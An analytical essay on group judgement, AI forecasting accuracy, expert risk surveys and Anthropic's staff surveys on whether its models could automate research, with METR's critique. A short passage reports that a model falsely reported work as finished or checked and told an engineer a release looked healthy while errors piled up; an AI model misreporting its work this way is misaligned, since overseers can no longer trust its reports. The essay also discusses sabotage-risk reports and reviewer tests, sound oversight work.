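Votes can become correlated when voters defer to the same person. In the standard model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with a certain probability and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two voters is the square of the probability of copying. If staff copy the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25, so however many of them vote, they are worth no more than four independent voters.

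Karge also finds that large groups still become almost certain to be right if each voter's probability of copying the leader is less than d/(1 + d), where d is the gap between a voter's chances of choosing the right and the wrong option. Voters who are right 60% of the time have a gap of 0.2, so they must copy the leader less than one time in six. If they copy more often, a mistaken leader makes the majority wrong too, and a large group is right only as often as the leader is. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%.

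The threshold doesn't depend on how competent the leader is, but crossing it does less harm if the leader is usually right. People often follow somebody because that person knows more. Pivato notes that the philosopher David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders make a majority more reliable under certain conditions.

Whether a good leader helps depends partly on the size of the group. Suppose the leader is right 80% of the time, each voter alone is right 60% of the time, and each voter copies the leader half the time. Copying raises the accuracy of a five-person majority vote from 68% to 79%. With 101 voters, accuracy falls from 98% to 80%, because the group was already more accurate than the leader and now repeats the leader's mistakes.

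That comparison favours the large group because it assumes that the 101 people would otherwise be independent and unbiased. If they are biased, they may do best by following somebody else. In the go/stop example, when "stop" was correct, the 101 staff chose it 16% of the time. If each of them copied a colleague who recognises 80% of such cases, and did so half the time, the group would choose it 80% of the time. Copying helps only if staff can tell who is better informed. If they defer to somebody who leans towards "go" even more than they do, they will miss more of the "stop" cases.

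Even a good leader can also have too much influence. Kaniovski and Zaigraev describe a 2024 model by Mulligan in which the leader's influence makes voters both more competent and less independent. Unlimited influence is never best in that model, because at some point the loss of independence outweighs the gain in competence.

### When voters influence one another

Most influence in a company passes between colleagues. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who have no reliable information of their own. A few people never change their minds, and more of them support the right answer than the wrong one. Each of the others repeatedly meets someone and usually copies that person's view, but sometimes takes the opposite one. Everyone votes after many of these meetings.

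A majority is still more likely to be right than a randomly chosen member, but less likely than if the voters had listened only to the committed people and ignored one another. Suppose the committed people carry weights of 5 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and the others always copy. Each voter is then right 71% of the time. The majority of a very large group would be right about 89% of the time if the voters influenced one another, and almost always if they did not.

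A majority's accuracy also depends on how voters are connected. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with about eight contacts each. Majorities did worst in networks with a few highly connected people, who in effect became extra opinion leaders. Majorities did better where people mainly influenced their neighbours, because mistakes in one part of the network were less likely to spread to the rest. A lab where most staff follow the same few senior researchers is closer to the less accurate kind of network. Even in the best network, majorities did worse than when voters didn't influence each other at all.

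Voters in the model copy conclusions but never exchange evidence, although exchanging evidence is the main reason to talk before a vote. The model therefore cannot show whether discussion helps people who share evidence, which is a question for experiments on deliberation.

Kaniovski and Zaigraev model jurors who learn over time, but they assume that jurors become less accurate as they come to agree. In their main example, juries of three or five are less accurate than one person learning alone. Juries of seven or more can do better, unless even a fully trained juror would be right only about half the time or almost always. Larger juries also have an advantage because the model caps the correlation between jurors at 0.5 for a jury of three and about 0.17 for a jury of seven. A real committee of seven who had worked together for years could well be more correlated than that.

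## Do experts judge AI better than crowds do?

AI experts have predicted the pace of AI progress better than the public and professional forecasters have, though they still underestimated it. Nobody has shown that experts are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe. Their estimates of that risk range from almost zero to near certainty, so a lab that decides to follow the experts still has to choose which ones.

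### Can a varied team beat the best individuals?

Condorcet's voters choose between two given answers, but much of the work on a safety problem comes earlier, when people look for a flaw or a way to fix it. A varied group might find flaws or fixes that its most able members would miss. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, present a theorem that, under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a diverse population beats a team of the best individual performers.

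In their model, every possible solution to a problem has a score. A problem-solver starts from one solution and improves it until their method yields nothing better. In a team, each member takes over where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when nobody can improve the solution. A person's ability is the average score they reach alone across all starting points. The theorem assumes that nobody always finds the best solution alone, and that somebody in the population can improve any lesser solution. It also assumes that the pool of candidates is very large.

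Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and people are equally likely to start from any of them. Ann can improve solution 1 or 2 into solution 3, but can't get from 3 to 4. Ben can only improve solution 3 into solution 4. Working alone, Ann averages 3.25 points and Ben 2.75. Two people who think like Ann still average 3.25, because the second gets stuck where the first did, but Ann and Ben together always reach 4. If half of a large population thinks like Ann and half like Ben, a randomly chosen pair averages 3.5 points, more than a pair of top performers, who both think like Ann.

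In simulations, Hong and Page also placed 2,000 solutions with random scores from 0 to 100 around a ring and gave each problem-solver three step sizes for looking ahead. With steps of up to 12 places, a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached about 94.5 points on average, while a group of the ten best reached about 92.6. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they got stuck at the same places. University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports the same pattern for random groups of 20 and 40.

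The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem to defend democracy in *Democratic Reason*. Landemore argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a political problem will need, so the simplest way to have them all is to include everyone. Landemore called this claim "Numbers Trump Ability".

Critics object that the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. In a 2014 article, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments "fundamentally flawed". A large enough pool contains many copies of the best performer, so the team of top performers has only one method, while the random team is large enough to include every method the problem needs. A manager who knew this would hire one person with each of those methods.

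Romaniega Sancho argues in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) that the mathematical presentation may hide how simple the theorem is, and that Landemore's argument therefore has the same problem. Romaniega Sancho also disputes Landemore's reading of the "Diversity Prediction Theorem", which states that the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates.

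The equation is always true, but that doesn't mean a group will improve by becoming more diverse. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 125. Their average is 105, which is off by 5. If the third person guesses 155 instead, the variance almost quadruples, from 217 to 817, but the average is now off by 15. The worse guess increased the variance, but it increased the average squared error of the individual guesses by even more.

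The theorem has defenders. Page had already stressed in *The Difference* (2007) that diverse teams do better only under stated conditions. Thompson had also suggested that the random teams in the simulation succeeded because of randomness, not diversity. Defenders reply that a random team wins because its members cover more step sizes, which would help however they were picked.

Later modelling narrowed the claim. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how random the ring of solutions was. When nearby solutions have unrelated scores, skill at one problem hardly helps with the next, so the "best" solvers are not experts in the usual sense. On more orderly problems, skill carries over and the best performers can do better than a diverse group. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the original models in *Modeling cognitive diversity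 in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The theorem still supports a modest claim, that a weaker colleague who thinks differently can add more than a stronger one who thinks like everybody else. This applies best where people can recognise a better answer once they see it. An outsider who finds a way around a model's safeguards can demonstrate it, and the lab's engineers will have to agree. No similar demonstration can show that a lab should hand over its research, so the theorem supports inviting varied people to look for flaws but gives little support for letting them vote.

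### A few proven judges

A lab can average the estimates of a few good judges instead of relying on one expert or on everyone. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed this method in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). They ranked people by some sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their last few judgements, and averaged the estimates of the top five. In simulations and on 90 existing sets of judgements, including economic forecasts, this average was accurate in nearly all settings. Averaging everyone's estimates and trusting the single best judge each did well in some settings and badly in others.

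A small group of the best judges can be nearly as accurate as a whole crowd when people's errors are independent, and much more accurate when many people share the same error. In a made-up example, fifty people estimate a quantity. Five of them typically miss by 10 and the other 45 by 30. If all their errors are independent and unbiased, the average of all fifty typically misses by about 4, the average of the best five by 4.5, and the best individual by 10. If the 45 have instead all read a misleading article that shifts their estimates by 10 in the same direction, and their typical error is still 30, the average of all fifty misses by almost 10, while the average of the best five still misses by 4.5.

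It also tolerates mistakes in picking people. If two of the five turn out to be weak judges, the average of all five misses by about 9 when the errors are independent. A lab that relied on one person and picked a weak judge would miss by 30. Log-odds weights require a measure of everyone's competence, but this method needs only a rough ranking based on some past answers.

Reputation is a poor substitute for those answers. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to make tens of thousands of forecasts, and scored them over almost two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that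 they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were hardly better in their own fields than well-read outsiders, and the most famous forecasters did worse than the others. People who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than people with one big theory.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting contest funded by the US intelligence agencies. About an hour's training in probability and common biases made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. The top 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead in the following years, so their success was not just luck. Few were specialists in the subjects they forecast. However, their success was on questions about the next few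 months, in a world that was changing slowly.

### How well did anyone forecast AI?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, tested superforecasters against experts on AI and other threats. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

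The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

Those forecasts can't be scored for decades, but by mid-2025 the institute could score many of the shorter ones. Across all subjects, it found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025. Across this question and three about test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

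Forecasters often measure such misses with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The experts were slightly less wrong, but both groups did worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

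The institute has since built a larger panel, which it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy and colleagues, describes its first results. The institute surveyed 339 experts (76 leading computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time of the survey. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of their forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' predictions.

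In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd is a member of the panel and co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, including on careers in AI safety.

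| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of each group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
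| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year in which AI first solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. The researchers in the last row had all published at top conferences, and they were off by almost three decades. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who predicted it,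 and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one very quickly.

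Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions that volunteers had made about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 13 percentage points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Most of the expert panel were less accurate on FrontierMath than these volunteers, even though the panel made its forecasts months later. Most panellists expected AI to score below 32% on a date that turned out to be a year after it had reached 40%.

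How accurate company leaders' predictions look depends on the scoring. Todd found that when leaders promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a prediction as wrong if it misses its date. By September 2026 it had settled five bold predictions by AI leaders and pioneers, and only one had come true. The four misses included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of how soon AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong since 2018.

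Anyone who always expects AI to speed up will look like a good forecaster in a period when it did. The questions in the table mostly measure that one trend, so somebody who was right about one was likely to be right about the others. The formula for the effective number of voters also applies to questions. If errors on ten questions have an average correlation of 0.7, the ten provide about as much evidence of a forecaster's skill as 1.4 independent questions. The superforecasters' caution was also right in some cases. Like most people, they expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

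### Revising a forecast in a few months

Even forecasters who work on AI full time have had to change their minds quickly. The research group AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, making it one of the more accurate forecasts.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a lab would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* left the group's dates almost unchanged and said its members felt "somewhat more confident". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

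In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before the revision, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

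Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the group had published its earlier probabilities, so anyone can see how surprised it was. But the revision relies most on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI would be speeding up progress only a little, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. If many forecasters now shorten their timelines because of the same report, their agreement will add little evidence beyond the report itself. The post also argues for an urgent pause, so readers might wonder whether its writers' hopes affect their forecasts, although readers can check their reasons and calculations.

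### Does forecasting skill carry over to safety?

Someone who can predict a test score may not be able to tell whether a system is safe. A test produces a number on a known date, and forecasters can extend the trend in past scores. Safety depends on how a model behaves in situations that nobody has tried, and on whether people would notice if it misbehaved. The scored forecasts are good evidence of who understood the speed of AI progress, but they barely help identify who can judge a safety case.

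The 2022 tournament comes closest to a direct test. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not have settled the disagreement about risk.

Waiting for evidence would not settle the question quickly either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The first would give a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second 35%. Ten safe years would favour the first forecaster by only 2.6 to one. A catastrophe would favour the second by ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to be much use. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) bases an argument for caution on this problem in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human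 AI will kill everyone at about 50%.

A decision also calls for a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if a lab takes a certain step. To choose between pausing and continuing, a lab has to compare the risks of each, but it will only see the outcome of the option it chooses, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. These systems make good forecasts much cheaper to produce, but a lab trying to find out whether it can trust AI systems couldn't rely on an AI system's opinion alone.

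Forecasts of how fast AI will progress still matter for safety, because experts think faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel's experts judged a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI to be about five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of the world's population.

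Experts who underestimate progress could therefore underestimate risk. An expert might believe that the risk is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, and that rapid progress has a 20% chance. The expert's overall estimate would be 1.8%. If the chance of rapid progress is really 80%, and the other two figures stay the same, the overall estimate should be 4.2%. A lab that consults experts should ask for each figure separately, so that it can update the overall estimate when the speed of progress becomes clearer.

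### How far apart are the experts on risk?

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, 1,321 of them answered it, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

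The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A lab that refused to run a risk above 10% would go ahead if it used the researchers' median answer and stop if it used the mean. The lab can't choose between the two figures on statistical grounds alone. The median limits the influence of people with extreme views, but it also doesn't reflect how worried they are, and they could be right.

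Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates that run from less than 0.01%, from Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy. Some of this spread arises because some people mean extinction and others include losing control permanently. But people with similar credentials also disagree. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, yet Bengio's estimate is 20% and Hinton's is 10% to 20%. If Bengio and LeCun mean the same thing, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 40, whatever the best estimate is.

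Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in the 2023 survey differed by more than 69 years between a question about automating all labour and one about machines that could do most jobs as well as people. The two ideas differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. The results also change from one survey to the next. AI Impacts reports that expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier in just 14 months. In a *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics have misunderstood its methods and underrated its reliability. But researchers' beliefs could be poorly founded even if the survey measures them accurately.

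Labs can therefore defer to experts only to a limited extent. Experts' estimates are too far apart for a lab to act on any one figure, and nobody has a record that shows whose figure is best. The survey does rule out some positions. Half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5% or more, so a lab that called the danger negligible could not say that it was following expert opinion. Few of them would agree with a campaigner who called disaster almost certain. A lab can learn more by asking why experts disagree, and which tests would change their minds, than by averaging their answers.

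### Who counts as an expert?

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. The people at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median answer of about 50%, ten times that of the researchers. They had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and they answered more than two years later than the researchers did, when AI was much more capable. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a meeting of AI safety leaders, the 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Readers of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* questioned whether all of them were leaders. They also listed groups, including academics and campaigners for a pause, whose different views a single average would hide.

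Broader groups worry about a wider range of harms. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the threat to human existence was not the main answer. The researchers' ranking of risks was surprisingly close to the public's. People who worry more about other harms can still want to slow AI development. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

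The word "expert" also covers different kinds of knowledge. An engineer who trains models may be the best judge of what the next one will be able to do, a biologist of whether its advice would help somebody make a weapon, and a security specialist of whether thieves could steal its weights. None of this knowledge makes a person good at estimating the chance of a disaster that depends on all three. In the tournament, an expert on one threat was a layperson on most of the others. A lab can split the decision into smaller questions and put each one to people with a relevant track record.

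People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Imagine 100 equally able researchers, of whom 80 put the risk at 2% and 20 put it at 30%, for an average of 7.6%. If the more worried group is five times as likely to take jobs in AI safety, the average among safety researchers will be 17.6%, even though nobody has changed their estimate. Selection lowers the average at companies that build AI, because people who think the technology will probably kill everyone are less likely to join. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

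Experts can also have a financial interest in the answer. Many AI researchers work, or hope to work, for companies whose value depends on continued progress. Many safety researchers depend on donors who are worried about catastrophe, and their work would matter less if the danger turned out to be small. For example, in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 specialists, the Institute for Security and Technology names the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, as its partner and supporter. The survey's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, says that 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead. The Future of Life Institute's support doesn't prove that figure wrong, but it is a reason to check the choice and wording of the questions.

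Company leaders' interests are harder to interpret, because a warning can also help a business. After Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026), an article from The Conversation, asked whether this was a safety measure or a strategic retreat. A slowdown can protect the companies already ahead, and fast progress can please their investors. A lab therefore can't tell which way to adjust someone's estimate just from knowing that they have an interest.

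A lab could instead choose a small panel whose members have different employers and funders and disagree about the risk, and ask them for predictions that it can check within months. For example, it could plant sabotage in some of its AI systems' work and ask each member beforehand what share the reviewers will catch. A few dozen such questions would show which members understand the safeguards that the decision depends on, which is a better reason to listen to them than a title or a famous prediction. The questions would not measure anyone's skill at foreseeing a catastrophe.

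## What do lab staff know, and what distorts their judgement?

Lab staff have no vote on whether to hand AI research over to AI systems. The closest thing so far is a survey from early 2026, which Anthropic used as its main evidence that a new model could not replace a junior researcher.

### A survey of 16 people

The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Under the policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold for automated research if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests meant to rule this out. In one test, models rewrite low-level code to make it run faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast using an experimental set of tools.

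Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It asked them to assume better tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

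Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

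Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would count as a warning. It expected that a model over the threshold would get many of them, from most or all parts of the company. The survey results were only advice to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision.

Anthropic admitted that its case was weaker than for any earlier model and that models in the near future would probably cross the threshold. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The report reduced the harm that a wrong survey answer could do. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", but he agreed with the decision to release the model and thought every other lab's system was worse.

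### METR's objections

The survey was also the main evidence in a section of Anthropic's February risk report where the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the survey questions and other unpublished material when it examined that section in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

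One of its main objections was to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. Sixteen such answers are therefore compatible with staff believing there is a nearly 50% chance of reaching the threshold within three months, and a claim that the risk is "very low" needs much stronger evidence.

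METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged staff to understate the model's abilities. Staff could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated these problems, and the small sample, as minor. But if 17% of staff had thought the model was ready, a random sample of 16 would have had a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them.

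The follow-up conversations may also have introduced bias, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk. Suppose that eight of the 16 really think replacement is likely and eight think it unlikely, but two people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still eight to eight. If the lab then contacts only the eight who ticked "likely", two of them will correct their answers, and the count will become ten to six against. Both corrections are genuine, but the result is now wrong because the two people who mistakenly ticked "unlikely" were never asked. To avoid this, the lab would have to ask everyone to explain their answers, or nobody.

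People may also find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of what they said. It also learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person's response as a "no" and said the person was "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

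Even a perfect survey on this question would have missed part of the danger. AI systems could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR pointed out that progress might then speed up enormously, even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. So it found evidence that outsiders could collect more convincing than the answers of people who worked with the model.

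METR recommended several changes:

- Add an answer close to "very low", such as a chance below 1%, or let people give any percentage.
- Survey more people, and describe what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule the threshold out.
- Track other measures that might reveal a speed-up earlier, such as gains in the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

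The reviewers were not completely free either, because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything from the text, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### From a survey to one person's judgement

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its staff again about its next big advance, Claude Mythos Preview. Of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up with them.

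Before any follow-up, five out of 16 people (31%) had given a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five out of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far more capable, so the survey didn't register a large change in what it was meant to measure. With samples this small, the true share could have risen a lot without showing up in the results. Staff may also have raised their idea of what an entry-level researcher does as the models improved.

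By then Anthropic had also adopted its current threshold, which concerns its whole research staff or the pace of AI progress. The staff had answered a question about one junior job, so even a unanimous "yes" would not have meant the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote only that the answers were consistent with its conclusion.

The decision rested mainly on day-to-day experience. Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. This was a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

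In its system cards for later models, which report its safety tests, Anthropic kept this reasoning and reported no new survey about replacement. For Mythos 5, which the public can use in a more restricted form called Fable 5, Anthropic cited mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses to support its judgement. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case the model was searching for only one type of error, and it told an engineer that a software release looked healthy while 77,000 errors of another type piled up.

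Such examples are easier to check than an officer's impression, and they show what kind of supervision the model needs. They are less useful for deciding whether it could replace a team. Human engineers also make mistakes, so the figures would be more useful alongside a count of human errors. Anthropic used Claude to find the problems in the transcripts, which could also have affected the count.

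| Model | Staff asked about replacement | Worrying answers before any follow-up | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 5 | Staff survey |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 5 | Day-to-day use, as judged by the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None reported | None reported | Day-to-day use, with examples of mistakes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None reported | None reported | Day-to-day use |

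For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also used a new test called CoBench. The model is given a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. This is much closer to the real work than a coding puzzle, and unlike a survey, it has right answers. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

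METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But this conclusion was not independent of the Anthropic staff's judgement, because METR worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that assesses AI research ability.

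Anthropic says its confidence has fallen, partly because it sees early signs of a possible speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, which suggests that the company may be close to its own threshold. After Anthropic released the next version in November, Mowshowitz (2026) titled the automated research section of a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

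### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Alongside the question about replacement, Anthropic asked staff how much more they got done with AI. The answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700% more, with a median of 100% (twice as much) and a mean of 152%. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was roughly a fourfold increase compared with using no AI. A few very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.

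Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of AI progress had less than doubled, even with a fourfold gain in staff output. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and the number of chips they have doesn't rise in proportion to their ideas. Anthropic thought that doubling progress in this way would require a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold.

That statement implies a rough formula. If progress rises as a fixed power, e, of researchers' productivity, then:

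speed-up in progress = (gain in productivity)ᵉ

A fortyfold gain doubles progress if e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and could take the company over its threshold. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on e, which employees can't observe in their own work, as on their survey answers.

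The fourfold figure may be wrong. In a statement that Anthropic published with its later model, METR said it suspected staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. METR did not try to produce a better figure.

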